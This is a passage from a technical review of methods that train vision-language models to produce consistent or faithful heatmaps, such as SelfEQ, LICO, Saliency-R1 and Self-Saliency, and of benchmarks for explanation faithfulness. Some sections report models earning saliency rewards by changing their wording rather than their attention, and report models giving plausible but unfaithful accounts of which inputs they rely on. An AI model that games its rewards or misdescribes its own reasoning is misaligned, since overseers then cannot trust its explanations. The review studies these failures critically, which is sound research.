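with λ = 1. Suppose a photograph has two cells, a frisbee and a tree. The map for "frisbee" is (0.9, 0.1) and the map for "disc" is (0.1, 0.3). Only the frisbee cell reaches 0.8 in total, so it is the whole region. L_sim is 0.34, and it would fall if either map moved towards the other. L_cst is 0.3, all of it because "disc" scores only 0.1 on the frisbee where the formula asks for 0.4. Raising that score lowers both terms, so the word the model knows teaches it the word it doesn't.

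The region term does not rule out all uninformative maps. If both maps are blank, no cell reaches 0.8, so the region is empty and the term has no values to raise. If both maps equal 0.5 everywhere, the whole loss is zero. It is also zero if every phrase gets the same uniform patch of heat in the middle of the image, because no term compares phrases with different meanings.

The model avoids these solutions mostly because of the rest of its training. He et al. keep ALBEF's original losses, which require the model to tell matching texts from mismatched ones and to fill in hidden words. These losses penalize the model for ignoring the text, though they include no target for where a heatmap should point. The published schedule also reduces the weight of L_SelfEQ to zero by the end of the second pass through the data, leaving only the original losses after that.

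### How much the paraphrases added

The main test is the pointing game. The table gives accuracy in percent after training on Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with descriptions of individual regions. RefCOCO+ has two test sets, A for people and B for other objects. The last row shows results for AMC, a method that trains on marked regions.

| Training | Flickr30k | ReferIt | RefCOCO+ A | RefCOCO+ B |
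|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ALBEF) | 79.38 | 59.72 | 69.35 | 53.77 |
| Phrases, ordinary losses | 78.75 | 65.86 | 72.30 | 54.22 |
| Phrases and paraphrases, ordinary losses | 78.05 | 64.57 | 71.55 | 53.51 |
| L_sim without L_cst | 68.26 | 55.96 | 66.42 | 47.21 |
| L_cst without L_sim | 80.94 | 66.57 | 73.33 | 55.88 |
| Full SelfEQ | 81.90 | 67.40 | 75.10 | 55.49 |
| AMC | 86.59 | 73.17 | 80.34 | 64.55 |

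SelfEQ beat the base model on all four test sets. These sets include phrases for different objects in the same photograph, so a model that drew the same heatmap for every phrase about a picture would miss many of the objects. On ReferIt, ordinary training on the same phrases gave 6.14 of the 7.68 points gained, so the paraphrases added little. On Flickr30k, ordinary training made the model slightly worse, so the gain there depends on SelfEQ's loss function. Adding the paraphrases as extra captions, without linking them to the originals, lowered accuracy on all four sets.

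Training with only L_sim, the term that directly measures how similar the two maps are, lowered accuracy below that of untrained ALBEF on every test set, by 11 points on Flickr30k. L_cst alone gave most of the improvement. Adding L_sim to it raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.8 points on three test sets and lowered it by 0.4 points on the fourth.

The paper's headline results come from two different models. The model trained on Visual Genome scored 67.40% on ReferIt, while the one trained on MS COCO captions scored 84.07% on Flickr30k but only 62.75% on ReferIt. For the COCO model, splitting captions into phrases helped about as much as the new loss. On Flickr30k, ordinary training scored 79.90% with whole captions and 81.18% with phrases, while SelfEQ scored 81.28% with whole captions. SelfEQ helped less with a set of noisier captions from the web, adding 2.15 points on Flickr30k and 3.32 on ReferIt.

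He and colleagues report no run with random or shuffled maps, the control that undermined the case for HINT. The risk is smaller here because the pointing game scores the heatmap itself, and disrupting a model's learned patterns is unlikely to move its heatmaps onto the right objects. Still, L_cst may help just by evening out regions that were already hot. Two extra runs would settle this, one pairing each phrase with the paraphrase of a different phrase and the other pairing each phrase with itself. The second run makes L_sim zero and leaves only the evening-out, since every cell in the region then scores at least 0.4.

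The main results also contain no measure of consistency, which is odd for a method built on it. He and colleagues show pictures in which "water" and "H2O", or "umbrella" and "brolly", give matching maps after training. The pointing game measures agreement with people, so a model could improve on it while still giving paraphrases different maps.

### What marked regions are worth

SelfEQ's closest forerunner is attention mask consistency (AMC), from *Improving Visual Grounding by Encouraging Consistent Gradient-based Explanations* (2022). AMC also trains a model through its gradient-based heatmaps, but the target is a region that a person has marked, which is agreement in the third sense. Its margin-based loss stops penalizing the model once the heat inside the region exceeds the heat outside by a set amount, so the heatmap doesn't have to fill the region exactly.

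Without marked regions to train on, SelfEQ scores lower than AMC by 4.7 points on Flickr30k, 5.8 on ReferIt, 5.2 on RefCOCO+ A and 9.1 on RefCOCO+ B. On RefCOCO+ B, its gain over ALBEF is less than a fifth of AMC's. Training with marked regions can correct a model that highlights the wrong object, but training with paraphrases only corrects differences between two heatmaps, so it can't fix an error that both share.

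SelfEQ can learn from any captioned photograph. Its COCO version, trained without any boxes, came within 2.5 points of AMC on Flickr30k. The Visual Genome version discards the boxes but still benefits from the region annotations, because people wrote the phrases about particular regions and each phrase describes one thing.

### Two wordings, one mistake

Suppose the model that recognises cows by the grass around them produces maps for "a cow" and "a heifer" that both score 0.8 on the grass and 0.2 on the animal. L_sim is zero because the maps are identical. The region of interest includes the grass, which totals 1.6, and leaves out the cow, which totals 0.4. L_cst is zero as well, so SelfEQ does not correct the model's reliance on grass. He and colleagues assume that places where the two maps overlap, or where the scores are large, tend to be correct, but here the maps overlap and score highest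 on the grass.

SelfEQ's paraphrases change only the main noun, which makes the model more likely to repeat an error. If it misreads "furthest away" in a phrase about a kangaroo, it will misread it again in the paraphrase. A deletion test also wouldn't expose a model that relies on grass to find a cow, because the model really does use the grass. Detecting that problem requires a human-drawn region to compare with the heatmap, or a photograph of a cow on a beach.

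Evidence of this comes from models' answers, not from heatmaps. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) asked medical models the same yes/no question about a chest X-ray in several wordings. They also replaced the X-ray with a plain grey image and, separately, with another patient's X-ray. The figures are for questions about whether a finding is present.

| Model | Rewording changed the answer | Same answer with a grey image | Another patient's X-ray changed the answer |
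|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4% | 85.0% | 19.6% |
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 71.2% | 26.4% |

MedGemma-27B was the most consistent model and the least affected by the image. Much of its consistency may therefore come from giving default answers that depend little on the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan describe a trade-off between consistency and use of the image, but their evidence covers only three models, and CheXagent doesn't fit the pattern. It changed its answers most often when questions were reworded, yet depended on the image less than MedGemma-4B did.

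Inconsistency is still a useful warning. In 200 X-rays with marked findings, the model put 8.4% of its attention on the finding when rewording changed its answer and 14.2% when it didn't. A model whose answers or maps change with the wording therefore probably has a problem, though stable maps don't rule one out.

### LICO: a clearer map of a different classifier

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so a SelfEQ map explains the tuned model. If the new map for "disc" highlights the frisbee, it doesn't explain why the original ALBEF missed it, and anyone using the original still doesn't know which parts of the image it relies on.

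The same is true of LICO (Language-Image COnsistency), by Lei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *LICO*, which trains an ordinary image classifier with help from CLIP's text encoder. Its loss is

L = L_CE + 10 L_MM + L_OT

where L_CE is the usual classification loss. L_MM compares distances. If the texts for "cat" and "dog" lie close together and far from "lorry", the features of cat and dog pictures should too. L_OT matches the classifier's feature maps to the individual tokens of the class's text at the lowest total cost, a calculation known as optimal transport. Consistency here is a property of features, and no term looks at a heatmap. After training, Lei and colleagues discard the text encoder, so what remains is a classifier that takes only images.

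On ImageNet, LICO raised the insertion score of Grad-CAM maps from 53.5 to 57.1, but the deletion score got worse, rising from 13.3 to 15.1. Each map is tested on the model that produced it, so the scores depend on the model as well as the map. A classifier that is more confident whichever pixels remain would raise both scores even if its maps were no better. Lei and colleagues could compare insertion minus deletion with and without LICO for five of the six explanation methods, and it improved for all five, by between 0.2 and 4.3 points. Classification accuracy rose from 76.13% to 76.27%.

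Fletcher, van der Klis and colleagues (2024) mostly failed to reproduce these gains in *Reproducibility study of "LICO"*. With a fifth of the ImageNet data, Grad-CAM's insertion-minus-deletion score fell from 27.3 to 20.4 when they added LICO. On a dataset with object outlines, the IoU fell from 0.185 to 0.141. LICO also slightly lowered accuracy on all four full datasets they tried, and lowered it from 28.5% to 18.6% when they trained on only 2,500 images.

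They also noticed that L_MM has a trivial solution of its own. LICO divides distances by a learned number τ before comparing them. If τ grows without limit, the scaled distances become nearly equal and the loss approaches zero, whatever the features are. Fixing τ at 1 didn't help in their test, so this is probably not why the gains didn't appear.

The replication is limited because the public code lacked the training loop and L_MM, so Fletcher and colleagues wrote these themselves. The code for L_OT also reduced each class's text to a single vector, which leaves no separate tokens to match. They conclude only that nobody can reproduce LICO from the paper and public code as they stand.

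### Cleaning up CLIP's gradients

A later method changes CLIP itself. Gong, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Visual Interpretability of CLIP via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, retrain the image encoder on ImageNet photographs without any text. For each photograph x, the training searches for the tiny change δ that moves the embedding furthest, then adjusts the encoder to resist it. Leaving out some random noise that they average over, the objective is

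minimise over f: the largest value over δ of ½ ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖² − h(δ)

where f₀ is the original encoder, f the new one, and h keeps δ small. Gong and colleagues show that this is approximately a penalty on the gradient of CLIP's similarity with respect to the pixels. The penalty pushes most of those gradients towards zero. A map made from the gradients is then bound to look cleaner, because the training has acted on the map almost directly.

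The maps also became more accurate. In the pointing game, accuracy rose from 25.77% to 71.15% for plain gradient maps and from 51.00% to 73.98% for Grad-CAM. Grad-ECLIP, which already worked well on the original CLIP, improved only from 86.61% to 87.40%. Anyone who only wants a readable map of CLIP can therefore get most of this benefit by switching to Grad-ECLIP, without retraining the model.

The model changed a good deal even though the loss pulls the new embeddings towards the old ones. Gong and colleagues tested a larger version of CLIP on datasets it had not been tuned for. At the strength used for the maps above, average accuracy fell from 72.95% to 60.99%, and accuracy on satellite images fell from 62.65% to 18.56%. The weakest setting lowered the average only to 70.11%, but it still halved accuracy on the satellite images. A map from the tuned encoder can therefore hardly explain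 how the original classified those images.

In one example, they connected each of the two encoders to LLaVA and asked what was in a photograph of a bedroom. LLaVA reported a cat on the bed with only one of the encoders. The heatmap suggests that LLaVA had mistaken a black bag for a cat.

### When a better model is the aim

Training can still be reasonable despite these concerns. He and colleagues wanted a model that finds objects, and the tuned model's own map is the right one for someone who will use that model. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that better internal grounding can make such models easier to interpret and more effective. It adds a loss that improves the patch maps given by the logit lens, the readout that ERCR also starts from. Gong and colleagues' tuned CLIP improved in more than its maps, as it still classified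 46.30% of images correctly under small deliberate distortions that reduced the original model's accuracy to zero.

On this view, the tuned model needs to be tested in its own right on everything people will use it for. SelfEQ's main results cover only pointing, so they don't show whether ALBEF became better or worse at other tasks, such as matching captions to photographs. If people are still using the original model, the new map is at best a guess about that model. People can check the guess by covering what the new map highlights and running the original model again.

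## Saliency-R1 and related training: making heatmaps match written reasoning

SelfEQ compares heatmaps for phrases given to the model. Many newer models also write their own text, from a one-line reason to a long chain of reasoning, and readers would like the heatmap to match it. Training can make the two agree more closely, but the result depends on the heatmap's target, which may be a person's written reason, a box a person drew, or the objects the model mentions.

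### MEGL: learning a heatmap from a written rationale

*MEGL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains an image classifier together with a language model that explains the classifier's predictions. The classifier predicts a label, and Grad-CAM makes a heatmap for it. MEGL multiplies the photograph by the heatmap, so that mainly the hot regions stay visible, and encodes the result with CLIP. It adds this encoding to the classifier's features for the whole photograph. The language model receives the sum and writes a rationale.

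The training loss is

L = L_pred + λ₁ L_text + λ₂ L_map

where L_pred is the usual classification loss. L_text compares the rationale with one from the dataset, whose words are t₁, t₂ and so on:

L_text = −Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | V, earlier words)

If the dataset's rationale for "cat" mentions pointed ears and the heatmap hides the ears, the language model should give "pointed" a lower probability, which raises L_text. The gradient of L_text flows back through the masked photograph to the heatmap, and then to the classifier's weights.

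L_map has two forms because few photographs come with a human map. Object-ME, which covers 40 kinds of object, has human maps for 402 of its 4,790 photographs, and Action-ME, which covers 127 activities, has them for 1,185 of 11,511. For photographs with a human map, L_map is the distance between Â and that map. For the rest, it is KL(Â ‖ Ā), where Ā is the average of the human maps. If people mostly mark the centre of a photograph, the second form pulls the heatmaps for photographs without a human map towards the centre, whatever the photographs show.

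Zhang and colleagues tested MEGL with two classifiers, ResNet18 (a convolutional network) and ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer). All figures are percentages.

| Classifier | Object-ME accuracy | Object-ME IoU | Action-ME accuracy | Action-ME IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 72.65 | 33.91 | 79.73 | 39.61 |
| ResNet18 with MEGL | 74.13 | 38.93 | 80.25 | 41.95 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.58 | 33.23 | 88.54 | 33.51 |
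| ViT-B/16 with MEGL | 83.17 | 35.21 | 89.81 | 36.81 |

Accuracy and IoU improved in every case. But methods that train on human maps without rationales had a slightly higher IoU in two of the four comparisons, so the rationales did not clearly improve the heatmaps' localization.

The ablation also provides little evidence that image and text explanations help each other. On Object-ME, ViT-B/16 scored 82.06% with only the human maps, 82.20% with only the rationales and 82.34% with both. These accuracies fit a test set of 719 photographs, in which case each score would differ from the next by one photograph. Adding the average-map loss raised accuracy to 83.17%, which would be six more photographs, although the average map has no information about any individual photograph. One would expect this pattern if the extra losses worked partly as regularisation, as they did for HINT.

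MEGL can also lower L_text without producing a good heatmap. The language model receives the classifier's features for the whole photograph, so it may write the right rationale from those alone. A heatmap equal to 1 everywhere would also leave the whole photograph visible to CLIP. Zhang and colleagues report neither a deletion test nor a run with random maps. They measure the text's faithfulness by CLIP's similarity between rationale and photograph, which was 0.670 for MEGL and 0.655 for a fine-tuned LLaVA. This similarity doesn't measure faithfulness to the classifier, because a rationale can describe a photograph well without giving the classifier's reasons. They also warn that the rationales follow templates, which may have inflated their other text scores.

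### Saliency-R1: a map that passes through the reasoning

MEGL generates its rationale after the prediction, whereas *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) works with models that reason in writing before they answer. The goal is for the answer to depend on the reasoning, and the reasoning on the relevant part of the image. *Saliency-R1* therefore builds a heatmap that traces the image's influence through the reasoning text to the answer.

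They start with the map for a single word. A language model gives each possible next word a score, called a logit. In every attention layer, the current position collects vectors from earlier tokens, including the image patches, so part of the word's logit comes directly from each patch p:

c_p = Σ over layers and heads of α_p (e · W_O W_V h_p)

Here h_p is the patch's internal state and α_p is the attention it receives. W_O W_V is the transformation that the attention head applies, and e is the vector that turns a state into the logit of the chosen word. Negative contributions count as zero. The model already computes all these quantities, so the map needs no extra run. The formula leaves out indirect contributions, which Gong and colleagues consider minor based on earlier work. However, VTRACE did much worse without them.

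To include the reasoning, Saliency-R1 replaces α_p with

α̃_p = Σₜ (attention from reasoning word t to patch p) × (attention from the answer to word t)

Suppose the reasoning contains the words "lantern" and "see". "Lantern" gives a patch 0.2 of its attention, and "see" gives it none. The answer gives 0.5 of its attention to "lantern" and 0.1 to "see". The patch's new weight is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.1. A patch gets zero if no reasoning word attends to it, even if the answer attends to it directly.

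The multiplication takes place within one layer and one head, but a transformer can't pass information from the patch to "lantern" and on to the answer in a single layer. Each token's attention output is computed from the previous layer's states, so information that "lantern" collects from the patch can reach the answer only in a later layer. Gong and colleagues call the procedure heuristic. The map is a reasonable guess at which patches contributed to the reasoning, but it doesn't trace a path the model's computation took.

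### Rewarding the share inside a box

Saliency-R1 adds up the maps for all words of the answer and compares the total with a box that marks the part of the image needed for the question:

R_saliency = saliency inside the box / saliency in the whole image

This is agreement in the third sense. The reward doesn't compare the map with the content of the reasoning, so a response that discusses a lamp can earn a full score if its map falls on the dog in the bounding box.

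The full reward adds one point for a correct answer and one for the right format. Training uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes eight responses to each question, and GRPO converts their rewards into

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The training then makes responses with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If all eight answers are correct and well formatted, which responses the training favours depends only on the saliency share. The questions and boxes come from a set of 8,080 examples. Before this stage, Gong and colleagues fine-tune the model on about 273,000 examples of written reasoning.

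The reward is the share of total saliency that lies inside the box, so a model can get a high reward while hardly using the image. If the total saliency is 0.010 and 0.008 of it lies inside the box, the reward is 0.8, the same as for a model with a hundred times as much saliency in the same places. Gong and colleagues expect responses that ignore the image to score low, but the formula doesn't ensure this. Image regions outside the box may also influence the answer directly, and the map leaves out this direct influence.

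### What the saliency reward added

Every version of the 7-billion-parameter model had extra training, so the version trained without the saliency reward is a better baseline than the original Qwen2.5-VL. The table shows Gong and colleagues' full results, averaged over nine benchmarks.

| Reward in the GRPO stage | Average score |
|---|---|
| Correct answer and format | 67.1 |
| Saliency only | 68.0 |
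| All three, with plain attention as the map | 67.8 |
| All three, with the reasoning words' own maps | 66.6 |
| All three, with the map through the reasoning | 68.6 |

The saliency reward added 1.5 points. More than half of the total gain came from SalBench, which tests whether models can find the odd one out in a picture. Without SalBench, the average gain is 0.8 points.

Training with only the saliency reward did better than training with only the correctness reward, even though it never rewarded a right answer. Perhaps relying on the right part of the image leads to right answers, or perhaps these benchmarks improve with almost any further training of this kind. The version that scored the reasoning words' own maps is some evidence against the second explanation, since it used the same boxes and did worse than training with no saliency reward. Training with boxes from other photographs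 would be a much better test, equivalent to the random-map control that undermined the case for HINT, but Gong and colleagues report no such run.

The maps moved towards the boxes, as intended. On held-out examples, the share of saliency inside the box was 19.3% for the original model, 25.3% after training without the saliency reward and 30.1% after training with it. Training without the saliency reward accounts for more than half of the improvement, and about 70% of the saliency still lies outside the box after training with it.

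In a user study, 12 volunteers rated the saliency maps for 10 questions on a scale of 1 to 5, based on whether each map was coherent and fitted the question, the reasoning and the answer. The average was 3.6 for the original model and 4.5 for Saliency-R1. The study measures plausibility on very few examples.

Gong and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests, but only on the 3-billion-parameter model before its saliency training. On a scale where the intact image gives 100 and a blank one 0, deleting the 5% of pixels their map ranked highest lowered the likelihood of a COCO caption to 71.0, compared with 76.4 for the next best method. Their map did worse than TAM on insertion, scoring 14.4 against 23.5 with 15% of the pixels restored. These results support the direct map as an explanation of the original model. The tests didn't cover maps traced through the reasoning, or maps from the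 model after it had been trained with a reward based on their shape.

An experiment with noise comes closer to testing the trained model. Gong and colleagues added weak or strong noise to the relevant region or to the background and measured accuracy. In the published table, accuracy rises as the noise gets stronger, so the column labels are probably in the wrong order. If the columns alternate between region and background, weak and strong noise in the region lowered the trained model's accuracy by 16.4 and 25.5 points, compared with 10.0 and 20.3 for the original model. Background noise lowered it by 8.0 and 15.4 points, compared with 6.9 and 15.4 for the original. On this reading, the trained model came to depend more on the relevant region. Gong and colleagues also write that background noise hurt the trained model less than the original, which is false with either column order. Since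 the comparison is with the original model, the extra dependence may come from the ordinary training.

### Self-Saliency: attending to what the reasoning mentions

*Look Where You Say You're Looking* (Berger, Chechik and Dalal, 2026) uses the model's own reasoning to decide where it should look, instead of treating one fixed box as the right place. Its method, Self-Saliency, splits the reasoning into sentences and keeps only those that describe the image, such as "there is a red car on the left". A separate detector, Grounding DINO, then draws boxes around the objects that each sentence mentions. This is still agreement in the third sense, but the model writes the text and no person draws the region.

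For each sentence, the score is

φ = average attention to patches inside the boxes / highest attention to any patch

If patches inside the boxes get an average attention of 0.02 and the most attended patch gets 0.05, φ is 0.4. The reward averages φ over the descriptive sentences and has a weight of 0.4, alongside rewards for correctness and format.

The attention comes from only two of the model's attention heads. Berger and colleagues chose them by running the original model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on a set of questions and computing the score separately for every head. They kept the two heads whose scores correlated most with correct answers, heads 28 and 31 in layer 22 of 36. This correlation does not establish that the heads help produce the answers, because an easy question could lead both to attention on the right object and to a right answer. However, Berger and colleagues cite separate work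 in which changing the model's internal states at layer 22 had the strongest effect on which place it described.

They evaluated the resulting models on 25 benchmarks because earlier papers had each chosen only a handful. All the trained versions in the table started from the same fine-tuned model.

| Training | Average over 25 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.1 |
| Fine-tuned on written reasoning | 62.7 |
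| GRPO without a saliency reward | 63.5 |
| Saliency-R1 | 63.6 |
| Self-Saliency | 64.3 |
| Self-Saliency, boxes from the question | 63.3 |
| Self-Saliency, fixed rectangle in the centre | 63.4 |
| Self-Saliency, divided by average attention | 63.2 |

Self-Saliency scored 0.8 points higher than the same training without a saliency reward, and did better on 16 of the 25 benchmarks. The gains were largest on SalBench (4.9 points) and on MathVision, a set of math problems with diagrams (4.0). On HallusionBench, which tests for hallucinations and visual illusions, it had the lowest score of the models compared, 55.7 against 63.2 for the original model.

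The published error bars imply a standard error of about 0.3 for each average if the benchmarks are independent. These error bars reflect only the choice of questions, not variation between training runs, so a gain of 0.8 is encouraging but not conclusive.

Saliency-R1 gained only 0.1 points in Berger and colleagues' comparison, compared with 1.5 in its own paper. They had to retrain it on a newer model, and they did not retune its reward weight, although they had tuned the weight of their own reward. Even so, the small gain suggests that the original result depended on the model or the choice of benchmarks.

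### Changing the words instead of the attention

The centre-rectangle control makes the evidence for Self-Saliency stronger than the evidence for Saliency-R1. It is similar to the random-cue control for HINT, but Self-Saliency's gain disappeared with the rectangle, whereas HINT's gain remained with random cues.

But the rectangle also differs from the real target in being fixed, whereas a model can change its own boxes by writing about something else. After training, the average response shrank from 230 to 150 tokens, and the boxes apparently grew from 53% to 57% of the image. To separate changes in wording from changes in attention, Berger and colleagues gave the same 200 pieces of reasoning to the models from before and after training. The two rewarded heads put 46.2% of their image attention inside the boxes in both cases. Across all heads in the layer, the share rose from 61.2% to 62.1%,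 a small but statistically significant increase.

The model therefore earned most of its reward by mentioning things that these heads already attended to. This could still be useful, because it may discourage claims that match nothing in the image, but it does not increase the model's attention to the objects it names. If the boxes cover just over half of the image, evenly spread attention would also put more than 46.2% inside them.

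Training can also raise the reward by lowering the peak. If the highest attention falls from 0.05 to 0.04 and the average inside the boxes stays at 0.02, φ rises from 0.4 to 0.5. Attention in these models peaks at the corners of the image, usually outside the boxes, and training did shift it away from the corners, mostly to other places along the border. Dividing by the average attention instead of the peak removes the advantage of a lower peak, and that version had no gain. But a lower peak can't be the whole explanation, because the centre-rectangle version still divided by the peak and had no gain either.

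A closer control would keep the boxes from the model's own sentences but score them with attention from a different image. The model could still earn reward by writing about large or central objects, but not by matching its words to what it attends to in the picture. If accuracy rose just as much, the gain would come from how the reward changes the writing.

Berger and colleagues report no deletion test, so their results don't establish that the answers depend on the attended regions. HINT found, by hiding objects, that attention can be a poor guide to which regions an answer depends on.

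### Putting deletion into the reward

Other researchers have tried rewards based on attention, with mixed results. *Do MLLMs Really See It* (2026) also rewards attention to boxed objects. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) tested a cruder reward for the share of attention going to the image as a whole. This reward brought little or no improvement and lowered performance on some tasks.

*Faithful-MR1* (2026) uses deletion to identify which words in a response depend on the image. After the model writes a response, the method masks the relevant boxes in the image and measures how much the prediction of each word changes. Words with a large change are treated as dependent on the image. A correct response earns an extra reward if those words attend to the image more than twice as much as the other words do. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the average score over seven benchmarks was 51.3,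 compared with 47.9 for ordinary GRPO, though some of the gain may come from an earlier stage that trains attention on the boxes directly. The reward counts attention to any part of the image, so the model can earn it without attending to the masked region.

*Evidence-RL* (2026) drops attention and rewards the effect of deletion itself. Let s be the fall in the log-probability of the model's answer when the method replaces a region's features with the average of neighbouring ones. It computes s for a region that should contain the evidence and for several other regions of the same size, then combines them as

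m = tanh((s_evidence − mean of s_other) / standard deviation of s_other)

Suppose s is 1.2 for the evidence region, while the other regions average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Then m = tanh(2) = 0.96, and a correct answer gets nearly the full reward for correctness. If the evidence region matters no more than the others, m is 0 and a correct answer gets half the full reward.

This reward is much harder to earn without using the region, because the answer must become less likely when the region is removed. The comparison regions also serve as a control in every example, since a model that reacts to any disturbance of the image gains nothing. One weakness is that the evidence regions are object boxes from an existing dataset, and the boxed object may not be the one that matters for the question. Another is that removing one region may change little when the evidence is redundant,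 so a well-founded answer would lose reward. Training on this signal raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average over nine benchmarks from 61.2 to 67.1, while the best earlier method in the comparison reached 64.0. After such training, a good deletion score would no longer be independent evidence, for the same reason that confidence drop is weak evidence for M2IB.

### What models say they rely on

Matching a heatmap to written reasoning helps a reader only if the reasoning accurately describes the model's behaviour. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested written claims about whether a model needs both of its inputs, using GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and eight open models.

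In one experiment, a model receives only one of two inputs. It gives an answer, predicts what it would answer with both inputs, and says whether the one it has is enough. The researchers then supply both inputs and compare the answers. The tasks include naming a film's genres from its plot summary and poster, and solving two mathematical problems that appear both as text and as a picture. In the last task, each input is three of a car's six camera views. The table gives the median share of cases in which the answer changed.

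| Task | Change the model predicted | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Parity of a function | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| Maximum flow in a network | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| Driving questions | 1.8% | 28.7% |

Each model did each task twice, once starting from each input, for a total of 80 settings. The actual change exceeded the prediction in 78 of them, and in the other two no answer changed. When models said their input was insufficient for the film task, they were usually right (median 77.6%). But they had said so in only 13.9% of the cases where the answer later changed.

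The film genre test is strict because adding or dropping one genre counts as a different answer. Treating genre sets that overlap by at least 75% as the same answer reduced the actual change only to 62.9%. The prompt may also have encouraged low predictions, since it included a sentence allowing models to repeat their answer if the missing input would add nothing. Removing that sentence for two models raised the median prediction on film genres from 10.3% to 32.0%, still well below the actual change.

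A second experiment gave the models both inputs and asked what they would have answered from each one alone. On film genres, the models' answers implied that the plot summary alone was enough in 48.8% of cases, but it was actually enough in 25.5%. Their answers also implied that neither input was enough alone in 14.3% of cases, when the actual figure was 38.0%. If a model understates its use of the poster in this way, its text map and written explanation could agree and both be wrong.

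For the driving questions, the dataset marks which camera shows the evidence. When a model's statements pointed to one half of the views, that half contained the evidence 97.3% of the time, compared with 86.9% when its answers pointed to one half. The models could often state where the evidence was even when their answers did not single it out, so their statements were plausible but not necessarily faithful. With only 55 driving questions, Javadov and colleagues treat this result as a targeted probe.

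The study removes whole inputs, whereas Saliency-R1 and Self-Saliency concern regions of one image, so its results apply to them only indirectly. Most of the models also answered without a long chain of reasoning. Javadov and colleagues repeated the test with reasoning switched on for two small models, and the gap between predicted and actual change moved by a median of 0.2 percentage points. A researcher could adapt the design to regions by asking a model which object its answer depends on, covering that object and running the model again, both before and after saliency training. If the training makes the reasoning more faithful, the model should more often name an object whose removal changes its answer.

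## Two benchmarks that test image and text explanations together

Many deletion tests remove parts of one input and leave the other intact. Gong and colleagues tested the heatmaps behind Saliency-R1 this way, and *DEX-AR* (2026), which explains models that write text, also removes only pixels in its tests. These tests can fail when the intact input contains the same information as the removed parts. Two benchmarks from 2026 try to avoid this problem. One masks image and text together, and the other uses artificial images with known correct explanations.

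### A perfect map with the worst score

Suppose that in the pneumonia example either the X-ray or the note is enough for the diagnosis. The model's confidence is 1 if its input includes a hazy patch in the X-ray or the word "pneumonia" in the note, and 0 if it includes neither.

A correct image map ranks the hazy patch first. Deleting patches in that order leaves the confidence at 1 throughout, because the word is still in the note. The area under the deletion curve is therefore 1, the worst possible result. Insertion starts with a blank X-ray and an intact note, so the confidence is 1 from the beginning and the area under the insertion curve is also 1, the best possible result. A random map, or one that ranks the hazy patch last, gets the same two scores.

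Ky and colleagues found real examples of this. When they asked a model "Is there a tennis racket?" and deleted the region people had marked as the racket, the model's confidence barely changed.

### Two rankings of the same methods

A benchmark from May 2026 compares nine explanation methods, including one that assigns random scores. It uses three models (LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and a small InternVL) and three sets of questions. RePOPE has questions about whether an object is in the picture, CVBench includes counting questions, and MMStar has questions chosen because answering them requires the image.

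Ky and colleagues first ranked the methods by insertion minus deletion, once removing only image patches and once removing only words. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, the number of pairs of methods in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. The correlation was −0.06 overall, 0.22 on RePOPE and 0.50 on MMStar. Nine methods form 36 pairs, so 0.50 means 27 pairs were in the same order and 9 in opposite order.

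The correlation compares methods' scores on the two tests, not their maps, so these figures don't show that the image maps and text maps disagree. Suppose a method always highlights the frisbee and the word "frisbee". If the model can guess the answer from the question, this method may do badly on the image test and well on the text test, which lowers the correlation even though its maps match. The correlation could also be 1 when every method's two maps highlight different objects, as long as the methods rank in the same order on both tests.

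The rankings also contradict each other less than the published overall correlation of −0.06 suggests. Averaging the published scores over the three models reproduces the correlations for RePOPE and MMStar and gives 0.39 for CVBench, so the rankings agree somewhat on each dataset. Weighting the three datasets equally gives an overall correlation of 0.44, so the −0.06 must depend on how Ky and colleagues combined them. With only nine methods, none of the published correlations differs significantly from zero.

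Some of the scores are hard to interpret. For Qwen2.5-VL, every method's average image score was between −0.005 and 0.008 on all three datasets, so the order of the methods means little. On RePOPE with LLaVA-1.5, the random method had a text score of −0.633. If it ranked the words in a new random order for each question, its score should average about zero, because insertion and deletion would leave random sets of words of the same sizes. One possible cause is that it used the same random order for every question. RePOPE's questions have similar wording, so that order could have ranked the key word near the end for most of them.

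### Synergistic faithfulness

To replace the one-sided tests, Ky and colleagues propose a score called synergistic faithfulness. It applies the interaction formula to the highlighted parts of both inputs. For each share k between 0 and 1, the deletion half masks the top k of the patches, the top k of the words, or both:

D(k) = f(both masked) − f(patches masked) − f(words masked) + f(nothing masked)

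The insertion half starts with everything hidden and reveals the same parts:

N(k) = f(both shown) − f(patches shown) − f(words shown) + f(nothing shown)

The score is the average of the areas under D and N. Unlike ordinary image insertion, the insertion half of the test hides the text while measuring the effect of the patches alone.

Both curves start at 0 and, at k = 1, equal the interaction between the whole image and the whole text, whatever the maps look like. A map can only affect the path between these two points, so even a random map receives part of the interaction as its score.

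The pneumonia example shows which saliency maps score well. In it, the X-ray has two patches and the note has two words, and the evidence is in one patch and one word. "Correct" maps rank the evidence first, and "reversed" maps rank it last. Joint deletion masks patches and words together and records only the model's confidence. The areas are calculated by joining the values at k = 0, ½ and 1 with straight lines.

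| What the model needs | Maps | Image deletion (lower is better) | Joint deletion (lower is better) | Synergistic faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray and note | Correct | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| X-ray and note | Reversed | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Either one | Correct | 1 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| Either one | Reversed | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Note only | Correct | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
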